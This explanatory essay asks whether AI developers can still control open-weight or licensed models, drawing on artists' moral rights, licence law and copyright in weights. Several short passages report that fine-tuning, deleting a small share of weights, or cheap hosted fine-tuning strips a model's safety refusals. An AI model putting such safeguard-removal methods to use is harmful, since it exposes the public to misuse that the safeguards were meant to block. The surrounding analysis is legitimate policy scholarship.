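# Can AI developers keep enforceable control over a model after its weights are transferred?

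## What does a developer hand over when it transfers model weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what the model does. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others give the weights to a particular customer, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and retrain the model without asking the developer.

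Developers often still attach conditions to the handover. They forbid certain uses, or require the recipient to impose the same conditions on anyone who later gets a copy. Residual control is the power to forbid, limit or undo uses and changes of a model after someone else holds its weights. How much of it a developer keeps depends on both law and engineering. A comparable power in art law is the right of integrity, which in many countries lets a painter who has sold a canvas object if the buyer alters it in a way that harms the painter's reputation.

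Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, hosts more than three million public ones. The company estimates that leading open models match the scores of top closed models on some benchmarks two to five months later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model turns an input into an output by running billions of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers used in those operations. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. The law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes weights as large arrays of numbers that do nothing without inference software, a separate program that carries out the operations. This software is rarely an obstacle for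 someone who has the weights, because developers usually store weights in a format that many programs can read, and the software can usually be rewritten without much trouble.

A developer that transfers a model's weights also hands over the product of its spending on development. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The recipient usually does not get the training data or the training code, which is why most models released this way are called "open-weight" rather than "open source". Without the data and code, the recipient could not easily repeat the original training, but it has no need to.

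Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights and behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes or to handle a minority language. The procedure resembles the original training, with repeated rounds of running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. It works equally well for purposes the model's developer would strongly oppose. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, further training can overwrite that refusal, because it is stored in the weights like the rest of the model's behaviour.

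Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which ordinary, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers removed a model's guardrails without fine-tuning, by deleting three percent of its weights.

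None of this is exotic. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, by the count that 凤凰网 reported. What the recipient does need is computers, and for the largest models a lot of them. Tse and colleagues think this confines the serious modification of frontier models to well-resourced groups. I̶t̶

 takes only one such group, however, to strip a model's safeguards and repost it, after which ordinary users can simply download the altered version.

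### Hosting a model and holding one

When a developer hosts a model, customers send requests and receive answers over a network, and the weights stay on the developer's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what the developer can do under this arrangement: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a copy that someone has downloaded.

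Henderson and Lemley give an example of how easily a company can enforce its terms when it hosts the model. A political action committee supporting Dean Phillips's US presidential campaign used OpenAI's model to build a "clone" of the candidate that talked to voters. OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the account of the clone's developer, without going to court. If the committee had run the model on its own machines, OpenAI would have had no account to ban, and would have had to find out about the clone and then sue.

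The host's control has limits. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the developer's interface, and researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's version of this service to produce a ChatGPT without safety guardrails. Monitoring also means reading material that may be confidential, and Henderson and Lemley find it unclear how much monitoring hosts do. Still, a host that discovers a problem can act on it the same day.

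### Three kinds of transfer

A developer may negotiate a licence, a signed agreement that permits a known customer to use the model on stated conditions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the limits of such a licence. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

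In the litigation that followed, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Public accounts describe deployment on classified networks and leave unclear who holds the weights, but Anthropic's control seems much the same as if it had handed them over. In September 2026 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful the month before. Neither ruling depended on whether Anthropic could enforce its usage terms. The episode does suggest that a customer large enough to negotiate terms can also refuse them.

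In a public release, the developer posts the weights with a licence and anyone can download them. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 this way in September 2026, in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it posted the weights only after the safety evaluations. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, soon recorded about 410,000 downloads under the company's own GLM-5.3 licence. Z.AI could not choose who downloaded the weights in the same way it had chosen its early testers.

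People also get weights from someone other than the developer, often for innocent reasons. Companies and hobbyists convert published models to run on particular chips and repost them. 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported that the chipmaker AMD had uploaded many such conversions of very large models. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises businesses to check the licensing history of any weights they get through an intermediary.

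Leaks and theft also transfer weights, and a thief has not agreed to any terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that theft could bypass even the precautions that developers take before a planned release.

### Four powers

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that once weights are public, "developers lose control". This is mostly fair as a description of the technical position, but control can be divided into four powers, and a developer might keep some of them while losing the rest.

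The power to forbid a use concerns what people do with the model, whether or not they have changed it. A developer that hosts the model can refuse a request for a forbidden use. After a transfer, it relies on a use restriction, a licence term that forbids using the model for stated purposes. Responsible AI licences are built around such terms. The developer must learn of a breach to enforce the restriction, and Tse and colleagues stress that a developer cannot watch what happens to downloaded weights or reliably trace misuse to its source.

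The power to forbid a modification concerns the model itself and is the nearest equivalent to an artist's right of integrity. A developer could care about this power even when the modified model harms nobody. Engineering as well as law might help enforce it, because researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive deliberate changes to the weights.

The developer also hands over the power to bind later recipients to its terms. The first recipient's promise gives little protection if later recipients have promised nothing. Developers try to solve this with a pass-on clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next, but compliance is patchy. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly repost models, or versions derived from them, under different licences, even where they should not.

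Finally, a developer may want to withdraw the model, perhaps because it has turned out to be dangerous. Revoking the licence makes further use a breach, but the licensee still has the file. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Sites such as Hugging Face can also delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model spread online, Meta sent takedown requests, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

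Repairing a model also involves withdrawing the flawed version. A host can replace the model for every customer at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer the new version and hope that people install it.

### Property and contract

All four powers depend on whom the developer can hold to its terms, which in turn depends on whether it has a property right or a contractual right. An owner can enforce a property right against anyone. The owner of a field can eject a trespasser who never agreed to stay out, and a copyright owner can sue a copier it has never met. Under the rule lawyers call privity, a contractual right is enforceable only against a party who agreed to the contract.

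Suppose a developer gives weights to a university on terms that forbid using the model for political propaganda or passing it on. The university posts the weights online, and a consultancy that has never seen the terms downloads them and starts producing propaganda. If the developer has only a contract, it can sue the university, but the university may not have much money and is not producing the propaganda. The developer generally has no contract claim against the consultancy. If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, the consultancy's unauthorised copying may be unlawful, whatever the consultancy knew or agreed to.

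The word "licence" tends to hide whether the developer owns a right in the weights. If it does, the licence permits something the law would otherwise prohibit, and the developer can threaten to withdraw that permission. If it doesn't, the licence is at most a contract. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably hold no copyright in their weights, which would make many licences much weaker than they look, though the question is unsettled. A contract generally binds only the parties to it. Technical measures avoid this limit, because a model that was hard to fine-tune would be hard for anyone to fine-tune, including people who never agreed to the contract.

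### Why developers want control and others resist it

Developers want control over their models partly to prevent harm. People have used open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and developers have few ways of stopping them. Licence terms also help to reassure governments. When a US agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect rights and safety, Meta pointed to the list of prohibited uses that came with Llama 2. A less respectable reason for wanting control is to limit competition. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model or its output to improve almost any other large language model, a restriction that Meta later dropped.

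Some people object on principle to use restrictions, even ones that look harmless. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), defends the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and a developer that forbids certain purposes limits the freedom to use. Others worry about who would exercise control. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents open-weight models as a tool that activists need against authoritarian governments, and a model that its developer could switch off remotely would serve that purpose poorly. Researchers complain that broad terms deter them from testing models for flaws. Midjourney, which hosts an image generator, had threatened to pursue users who infringed copyright, but removed the threat after researchers complained of its chilling effect.

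The two camps overlap. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian praises a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for the Māori language without asking anyone's permission. The broadcaster built them under its own licence, which was written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

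## How does an artist's right of integrity survive the sale of the work?

An artist's contract with the first buyer of a painting does not bind later buyers, and a developer has the same problem with later holders of its weights. Many countries avoid this for artists by giving them a right of integrity, which a painter can enforce against any current owner, including a later buyer who never promised the painter anything.

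### The treaty rule

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, sets out the right of integrity. In the English text, an author may object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work, or to other derogatory action in relation to it, that would be "prejudicial to his honor or reputation". This right is separate from the economic rights in the work, such as the right to sell copies, and the author keeps it after transferring them.

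The treaty sets a minimum, and countries can go further. The minimum covers only changes that harm the author's honour or reputation. After the author's death, the right must generally last at least as long as the economic rights. Each country chooses its own remedies.

*Authors' and Artists' Moral Rights* (Hansmann and Santilli, 1997) lists three other moral rights alongside integrity: attribution (the artist can insist on being named), disclosure (she can keep a work private until she is satisfied with it) and withdrawal (she can take it back after letting it go). The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for more than a century, partly because it objected to moral rights, and joined in 1989. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) then gave American visual artists rights of attribution and integrity, but it gave novelists and composers nothing comparable.

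### A refrigerator in Paris, a mobile in Pittsburgh

The French painter Bernard Buffet decorated a refrigerator and gave it to a charity auction. He had painted six panels but signed only one, according to Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases*. The buyer took the refrigerator apart to sell the panels separately, presumably because they would bring in more money that way. Buffet sued, and in 1962 the Paris court of appeal decided in his favour. The buyer could have kept the refrigerator or resold it whole, but owning it did not give him the right to cut it up and sell the pieces. The case became well known among American lawyers, partly through *The Refrigerator of Bernard Buffet* (Merryman, 1976), which discussed how the United States might adopt a similar right.

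The American sculptor Alexander Calder had no right of integrity when Allegheny County altered one of his mobiles. He had made the large black and white work for an exhibition in Pittsburgh in 1958, and a collector bought it and gave it to the county, which hung it in the airport. The art historian Alex Taylor writes that administrators feared the mobile would look like a "whirling saw that might decapitate travellers" and asked Calder to allow changes. Calder refused, but the administrators added weights to restrict its movement and repainted it in the county's colours, yellow and green. Calder was "very grumpy about it", Taylor says in Pittsburgh Magazine's *The Calder Mobile Returns to Pittsburgh International Airport*.

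Hansmann and Santilli write that Calder spent the last 18 years of his life trying to have the work restored to its original state. According to Taylor's history, though, Calder approved a coat of red paint in 1960, which came out closer to pink, so he was evidently willing to compromise on colour at least once. The mobile's black and white were restored for an exhibition in 1979, three years after his death. It now hangs in the airport's new terminal, and Pittwire's *Alexander Calder’s “Pittsburgh” mobile in airport terminal* (2026) reports that Taylor's wall label there mentions the repainting.

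Calder might have tried copyright instead. A copyright owner can forbid adaptations of a work, and repainting and reconfiguring a mobile is arguably an adaptation. But American law at the time presumed that an artist who sold an object also sold the copyright, unless the contract reserved it. Hansmann and Santilli assume that Calder had not reserved his. He therefore seems to have had no legal means of stopping the county, even though he was alive and famous and had refused permission before anyone altered the work.

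### Why the law dislikes restrictions that travel with objects

A servitude is a restriction attached to a thing that binds every later owner, whether or not they agreed to it. Servitudes are common on land. For example, a landowner can promise a neighbour not to build above a certain height, and whoever buys the land later may have to respect the promise.

Movable things are different. Suppose a carpenter sells a table on condition that nobody ever paints it. The carpenter can sue the first buyer for breaking that promise, because they have a contract. But if the first buyer resells the table, the second buyer can paint it. Hansmann and Santilli explain that under both European and American contract law, this is generally true even if the second buyer knew about the condition.

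The reasons for this are practical. The seller of an object seldom has more at stake than anyone else in what later happens to it, but a lasting restriction burdens every later owner. Each owner has to find out that the restriction exists and, if they want to do something it forbids, track down the person who benefits from it and negotiate.

Hansmann and Santilli suggest that the law makes exceptions when three conditions hold: unrestricted use by later owners threatens serious harm to the person the restriction protects, later owners can easily learn of the restriction, and they can get released from it without too much difficulty when release is appropriate. The right of integrity is one such exception. Another is a lender's security interest in a borrower's goods, which can bind people who buy those goods.

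In art, the harm comes mainly through reputation. Each of an artist's works advertises the others, so a botched one can lower the price of everything else the artist sells. Hansmann and Santilli compare this to a restaurant franchise, in which one branch can save money on ingredients while relying on the good name of the rest. The buyer of Buffet's refrigerator did something similar, since a single panel would have been valuable largely because Buffet had painted better things. A painter, however, has no continuing contract with collectors like those a franchise company can use to control its branches.

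Damage to a work can harm people besides the artist. Once a painter has sold most of her work, the collectors and museums that bought it have more money at stake in her reputation than she does. The public may also lose something if a well-known work disappears or changes beyond recognition.

Buyers can easily know about the restriction because the law imposes the same one on every work of art, so they don't need to look up the terms of the original sale. If each artist could set their own conditions, such as where a painting may hang and next to what, buyers would have to check the paperwork or a central register for every purchase.

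At least in countries that allow waivers, the right is easy to waive during the artist's lifetime because only the artist has to agree. Hansmann and Santilli consider letting every collector enforce the right, since collectors benefit from it, but reject the idea. If every owner of a Warhol could sue every other owner over a new frame, nuisance lawsuits would multiply and nobody could collect all the permissions. Even without that change, a waiver becomes harder to get after the artist's death, because the right usually passes to heirs, who may disagree.

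This account also helps explain why most other makers do not get the right. Inventors are creative too, but an invention does not usually gain value from its inventor's other inventions. Hansmann and Santilli give the example of the radio, which mattered to Marconi but did not depend on him for its value. Art also needs less modification than most objects because people buy it to look at, whereas a machine that only its inventor could adjust would be less useful. Several countries likewise exclude or limit the right for software.

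The reputational account is weakest for obscure artists. They have little reputation to damage and few collectors to protect, yet the treaty makes no exception for them.

### Other ways of keeping control

Copyright is also an exception to the rule against servitudes on movable things, and it gives writers and performers much of the same protection as the right of integrity. The comedy group Monty Python licensed its television sketches to the BBC with restrictions on altering them. The BBC sold rights in the sketches to the American network ABC without repeating those restrictions in the contract, and ABC broadcast a cut version. Monty Python had no contract with ABC but won in a US appeals court in 1976, under both copyright and trademark law. Hansmann and Santilli quote the court's reasoning that a "grantor may not convey rights greater than it owns".

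When a licensee forgets to pass on a model developer's terms, the developer could hope for the same result only if it also had a copyright.

An artist can also lease a work instead of selling it, with whatever conditions she likes in the lease. Hansmann and Santilli observe that artists tend to lend works that are unusually sensitive to handling, such as pieces with delicate moving parts. Leasing is rare for ordinary paintings because it delays the artist's income and requires her to stay in touch with whoever has the work. She could take nearly all the rent in advance, but then a court may decide that the "lease" is really a sale with a servitude attached, and refuse to enforce the servitude. Software companies run a related risk when they say they license copies rather than sell them.

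In most of continental Europe, the right of integrity forbids mutilating a work but not destroying it completely. VARA forbids destruction, but only of works of "recognized stature", which owners seldom want to destroy. Hansmann and Santilli think the European position makes some economic sense, because an owner will normally destroy a work only if nobody, including the artist, would pay enough to save it. An owner could still threaten destruction to extract money from the artist. Swiss law deals with this by making the owner offer the work to the artist for the value of the materials before destroying it.

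### Giving the right away and agreeing not to use it

The word "inalienable" covers two rules that people often confuse. One prevents the artist from transferring the right to someone else, who could then enforce it. The other prevents her from waiving it by making a binding promise not to enforce it against certain acts. France, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit transfer, but only France also refuses to enforce waivers.

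| Country | Can the artist transfer the right to someone else? | Can the artist make a binding waiver? | Does a waiver protect later owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | No, in principle | There is no binding waiver to pass on |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, in writing, for some or all uses | Yes, if the artist made it in favour of the copyright's owner or prospective owner |
| United States (visual art) | No | Yes | Apparently not: each later owner needs a new one |

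Article L121-1 of the French intellectual property code gives an author "the right to respect for his name, his authorship, and his work" and attaches that right to the author's person. An artist in France can consent to a change, but Hansmann and Santilli explain that she cannot make a binding promise not to change her mind later and go to court. French rights are also perpetual, and an author does not have to prove harm to honour or reputation (Bechtold and Engel, *The Valuation of Moral Rights*, 2017). VARA rights, by contrast, end when the artist dies.

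Parliament and Congress both barred artists from transferring the right of integrity, and Hansmann and Santilli think the British rule aims to prevent fragmented ownership. If artists could sell the right to strangers, anyone planning to alter a work might have to bargain with someone whose only interest in it was being paid not to object.

American law is less settled than British law on whether a waiver passes to a work's next owner. VARA does not directly address the question, but according to its legislative history, the waiver does not pass. In Italy, too, an artist can apparently waive objections only to particular alterations by particular people. A British company that wants freedom to alter a work, by contrast, can get one broad waiver and sell it along with the copyright.

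The French rule can apply even when artists have waived their moral rights under foreign law. Bechtold and Engel report that in 1991 France's highest appeals court blocked a French television channel from broadcasting a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, a black and white American film. The director and the screenwriter had signed contracts under US law that effectively waived their moral rights, which left the company that bought those rights completely free to alter the film in the US. The court blocked the broadcast because the waivers were not enforceable under French law.

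Germany goes further in one respect by making copyright itself non-transferable. The architect of Berlin's main railway station objected when the railway company replaced his planned vaulted ceiling with a flat one. His contract let the company make changes, but in 2006 a Berlin court held that this did not cover a change that defaced the design. It ordered the company to remove the flat ceiling, at an estimated cost of €44.5 million. The two sides then settled for an undisclosed sum, and the ceiling stayed. So a strong moral right can still end in a payment, and it mostly affects the two sides' bargaining power.

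### Should an artist be able to sell a waiver?

Hansmann and Santilli doubt the common argument that inalienability protects artists against buyers with more bargaining power, because refusing to enforce a person's contracts does not usually help her if she understands what she is signing. The argument works only if artists commonly undervalue the right and waivers usually do more harm than good. Where the law requires an explicit written waiver, they find it hard to believe that artists undervalue the right. They concede that a poor artist might be happier if she did not have to choose, at every sale, between her principles and feeding her children.

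They find a better argument in the interests of third parties. Suppose an elderly sculptor is short of money and has already sold nearly everything he made. A slightly disreputable company owns one of his best-known mobiles and would like to repaint it in its trademark colours. To use invented numbers, the repainting is worth $80,000 to the company and would cost the sculptor only $10,000, since he has little left to sell. If he sells the company a waiver for $50,000, he comes out $40,000 ahead and the company $30,000 ahead. But if forty collectors own his other works and each work loses $5,000 in value, the collectors, who had no say in the waiver, together lose $200,000.

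A ban on waivers only partly protects the collectors. They cannot sue or make the sculptor sue, so he could still take the money and not sue. But the company would then depend on his continued goodwill, which would deter many buyers. Hansmann and Santilli add that a ban might also help artists, because collectors may pay more for work by someone who cannot reduce its value later. An artist would struggle to make that commitment credible by contract, because her promise to one buyer would not benefit the next.

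One objection to the right is that many alterations are worthwhile. A building's owner may need to move a sculpture to install a lift, and the sculptor may be willing to permit it for a fee. If the sculptor cannot make a binding promise to allow such changes, the owner may avoid commissioning the sculpture at all. Bechtold and Engel summarise several American critics who argue along these lines. Mark Lemley, who later co-wrote the article on AI terms of use with Henderson, argued in 1997 that moral rights impede productive uses of works by raising transaction costs. Amy Adler argued that they give artists too much control and threaten artistic discourse.

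Hansmann and Santilli argue that the broader the right of integrity is, the more freely artists should be able to waive it. A ban on waivers does little damage if the right covers only mutilation and degrading treatment, because few waivers would have been worth making. If the right covers every alteration, the artist needs to be free to permit the harmless ones.

By this standard French law looks badly designed, because it combines a broad right with a ban on waivers. In 1992 a Paris court found that a director had violated Samuel Beckett's right of integrity by casting women in *Waiting for Godot*, contrary to the dead playwright's wishes. The court held that judges should not scrutinise those wishes. It awarded Beckett's heirs a symbolic one franc and ordered the director and his company to publish the judgment in three newspapers. An all-female production in Avignon seems unlikely to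 have harmed anyone who owned a Beckett manuscript. Bechtold and Engel note that later French decisions have diverged.

Some lawyers object that if artists can waive the right, every buyer will demand a waiver and the right will be worthless. Hansmann and Santilli reply that artists do not routinely waive it where the law lets them. In California, contracts for most commissioned works had no waiver clause, while contracts for large public works often did. That is roughly the pattern one would hope for, since developers and cities are the kind of owners most likely to need changes. However, the evidence is one practitioner's description of one state, and a large company with a standard form might well be better than a private collector at getting a waiver.

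### The trouble with "personality"

Many European lawyers would consider these arguments about prices irrelevant. They traditionally defend moral rights on the ground that an author puts some of their personality into a work by creating it. This forms a special bond between the author and the work, and the law protects the author by protecting that bond.

Nobody has explained very well what personality is, or how a person could put it into a painting. Defenders of moral rights borrowed the term from Kant and Hegel, who were mostly working on other problems. For Hegel, personality was a person's awareness of being a self, apart from any particular tastes or desires. For Kant, it had to do with the capacity to obey moral law. Both meant something that all people share, so it is odd to look for it in one painter's brushwork. Kant did write about authors, but his subject was the duties of publishers,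 who speak to the public on an author's behalf.

The German jurist Josef Kohler thought that a work begins as an image in the author's mind. It then takes on an inner form, the core that would survive translation, and finally an outer form on the page. Kohler thought the author's personality was present at every stage, so the law should protect all of the work. His account reasonably describes how somebody might write a novel, but it does not explain why the author's bond with the novel should outweigh the interests of other people, including those who have paid for it.

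Courts do not protect a work's integrity merely because the artist is attached to it. The artist Chapman Kelley planted a large wildflower display in a Chicago park, and years later the park district cut it to less than half its size and turned its ellipses into rectangles. Kelley sought $25 million for violations of his moral rights. Bechtold and Engel report that a federal appeals court rejected his claim under the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA) in 2011 because a garden, even if it was conceptual art, lacked the authorship and fixed form that the statute required.

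Hansmann and Santilli argue that protecting an artist's "personality" is largely the same as protecting her reputation, because the public identifies an artist largely with her body of work. This reading is useful because courts already know how to deal with reputation through defamation and trademark law. But a purely reputational right would not help an artist who is distressed by the mutilation of a work that no one else will ever see. Hansmann and Santilli accept that such distress might be enough to justify the right by itself, though they doubt that it explains most of the legislation.

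The choice between these justifications affects whether the right could extend beyond artists. A company can have a reputation, but it is much less clear that it has a personality to put into its products.

### What photographers would accept

Moral rights theorists tend to assume that authors care about these rights. Bechtold and Engel tested this by offering photographers money. In 2015 they set up a website called "The Photo Challenge", advertised it mainly on Facebook, and promised $10 for an exclusive licence to reproduce any photograph that was on topic and had some artistic value. The participants did not know they were in an experiment. After exclusions and dropouts, 202 people from 24 countries remained. Most described themselves as amateurs or beginners, and only 14 as professionals, so the prices may be a poor guide to what an established artist would want.

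The website then asked each photographer whether they would also sell permission to use the photo without naming them, to alter it, or to delete it. Because the licence was exclusive, the photographer could not use a deleted photo either. The website asked about two versions of each permission, one that the buyer could pass on to a third party and one that the buyer could not. For comparison, it also asked about a version of the reproduction licence that the buyer could pass on, which involved no moral right. Anyone willing to sell a permission named a minimum price of up to $100.

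An auction gave the photographers a reason to name their real minimum. The researchers divided the participants into groups and bought one permission per group from the person who asked the least, paying the second-lowest asking price. A photographer whose real minimum was $40 gained nothing by asking for $60, because her own bid would not set her payment and she might lose the sale. If she asked for $20, she might have to sell for $25.

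| Permission | Willing to sell if the buyer must keep it | Average price asked | Willing to sell if the buyer can pass it on | Average price asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the photo | Everyone, at the fixed price | $10 | 38% | $41 |
| Omit the photographer's name | 30% | $35 | 25% | $48 |
| Alter the photo | 24% | $39 | 33% | $48 |
| Delete the photo | 20% | $43 | 18% | $46 |

For any given moral right, most photographers refused to sell. Those who agreed typically wanted several times what they had accepted for the photo itself. The average prices exclude everyone who refused, and a refusal could mean either that the photographer would never sell the right or that $100 wasn't enough.

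About 62 percent of photographers would not sell even the comparison licence, a transferable reproduction licence, so much of the reluctance had nothing to do with moral rights. The effect of moral rights is better measured by the gap between the 38 percent who would sell that licence and the smaller share who would sell each moral right. For the right to alter, the gap was about 15 percentage points if the buyer had to keep the permission, but only about five points, and not statistically significant, if the buyer could pass it on. Bechtold and Engel suggest that photographers saw more reason for alterations when they couldn't predict what a later user would need.

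Photographers were least willing to sell permission to delete a photograph. This is in tension with the European rule that lets an owner destroy a work but not mutilate it, although losing a unique painting is very different from losing the use of a holiday photograph.

The results give some support to the British approach of letting artists decide. About three-quarters of photographers declined to sell a non-transferable right to alter their work, even though the money was real and no law prevented the sale. A ban on waivers would have stopped the others from making a deal they wanted, at an average price of $39. The experiment did not measure harm to third parties, which is the better argument for a ban, or test whether photographers would want a law that stopped them from waiving their rights.

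Bechtold and Engel conclude that the differences between American and European authors were small overall, and doubt that they justify such different laws. If legal tradition reflected what authors want, Americans should have been much more willing to sell the right to alter their work. They were more willing when the buyer could not pass the permission on, with 30 percent of the 56 Americans prepared to sell, against 13 percent of the French and Germans. But when the buyer could pass it on, 31 percent of Americans and 39 percent of the French and Germans would sell. There is little other evidence on the question, and *The price of creativity* (Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias, 2025) still described creators' preferences as almost unresearched.

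## Does a developer own anything in the weights it releases?

Bernard Buffet and Monty Python could sue people they had never dealt with because the law gave them rights as authors. A developer that wants to stop strangers from misusing its model needs a comparable right in the weights. Several scholars doubt that copyright, the obvious candidate, covers weights.

### A licence needs a right behind it

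A copyright owner can take legal action against a copier who never agreed to the licence, because copying without permission is unlawful. Henderson and Lemley note that many software developers enforce their licences this way. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence could be enforceable conditions on the permission to copy.

Copyright gives a developer control over released weights only if the developer owns a copyright in them. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use a word they looked up. The publisher supplied the word but doesn't own it. The licence for Meta's Llama 3 refers to "Meta's ownership of Llama Materials" and says that users own the modifications they make, but two parties cannot create a copyright by agreeing that one exists.

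Even a valid copyright would not make every licence term enforceable against people who never agreed to it. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are separate promises. Breaking a condition can be infringement, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. One appeals court finds infringement only if the broken term is connected to the rights that copyright gives the owner. A term requiring a notice on every copy has an obvious connection to copying, while a ban on using the model for medical advice has a much weaker one. Federal copyright law may also override some covenants.

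### Did anybody write the weights?

American copyright requires a human author. Under the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. For example, the Office will not register a poem that a model produces when a user asks for one about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chose the subject and style, but the model determined the rhymes and the words of each line.

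The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the human-authorship rule after the Office refused to register an image that he said his AI system had made by itself. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026. That decision left the rule in place but did not endorse it.

Henderson and Lemley think weights fail the same test. A weights file contains billions of numbers, such as the values 0.1 and 1.2 in a matrix in the third layer. Engineers choose the training data and method, but the training process sets the numbers. For example, researchers who want a model with a particular political outlook collect texts that express it and train the model until its answers lean that way, but they do not choose the numbers that produce those answers. Henderson and Lemley consider this control at least as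 abstract as writing a prompt.

Training a model does take far more judgement than typing a line about Shakespeare, and engineers can edit some specific behaviours directly. But American copyright does not protect effort as such, and direct edits affect only a small part of what a model does. At most, those edits might give the developer a claim to the edited part.

The other difficulty is that weights are functional. The US copyright statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, whatever form it takes. Weights arguably fall under this exclusion because their purpose is to determine how a computer turns an input into an output. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* cites a similar European rule, under which a part of a program is not original if its technical function dictates its expression. The post presents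 this as a harder obstacle for developers than the lack of an author.

That ranking seems doubtful. Training starts from random numbers, so a developer that trained the same model twice from different starting points would get two different sets of weights that did much the same job. The function therefore does not determine the numbers. But chance produced one set rather than the other, not anyone's taste, so this answer to the functionality problem brings back the authorship problem.

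### The analogy with compiled code

The best argument for copyright in weights is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Like weights, object code is generated by a machine, unreadable to almost everyone, and meant only to make a computer do something. A US appeals court nevertheless held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it is infringement.

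All of this is true of weights as well, and people who download a model copy the entire file. In the cases where American courts refused to protect functional parts of software, the defendants had generally copied only a functional element, such as an interface, and written the expressive parts themselves. So a developer can argue that it is not asking courts for a new kind of protection.

Henderson and Lemley reply that object code mostly derives from something a person wrote. The translation preserves the programmer's choices, so protecting the object code protects the programmer's text in another form. Weights are not a translation of any such text. People write the training code, but the same code could produce a model that writes medical notes or one that writes chess commentary, depending on the data, and the developer did not write most of the data.

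This reply seems right for general-purpose models, which developers train mainly on other people's material. It is weaker for a small model that a company trains on its own staff's work. Someone could argue that human expression went into the training and that some of it survives in the weights. But the weights do not preserve the staff's work in the orderly way that object code preserves a program.

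### The dataset and the software

If the weights are not a protected work, the developer might claim copyright in its dataset. American law can protect a compilation, such as an anthology, if the selection or arrangement shows some creativity, even if the compiler owns none of the contents. In *Feist* (1991) the Supreme Court held that an ordinary telephone directory did not show enough creativity. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that selecting "everything available for scraping on the internet" is creative, though they allow that deliberate, individual decisions about what to keep might be.

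Even if the developer held a copyright in the dataset, it would give little control over the model. The developer would have to show that the model was a derivative work, which requires substantial similarity to the original, and a file of numbers will rarely be that similar to a collection of web pages.

Henderson and Lemley also consider a more devious approach, in which a developer writes some text, trains the model until it memorises the text, and then claims that anyone who copies the weights is copying the text. They call this technically dubious and think no developer is likely to try it in court. Authors suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their books, and a developer is unlikely to want to support that argument.

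Copyright in the accompanying software is the most plausible of these claims but probably the least useful, since recipients seldom need the developer's own program. Even if a developer chose a format that no other program could read, others would work out how to write a compatible program. Henderson and Lemley think American law would allow this, because the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that Google's copying of a software interface was fair use.

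### The EU database right

European law may offer a way around the authorship problem. Under a 1996 directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The maker does not have to show creativity. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in changing the contents can start a new term.

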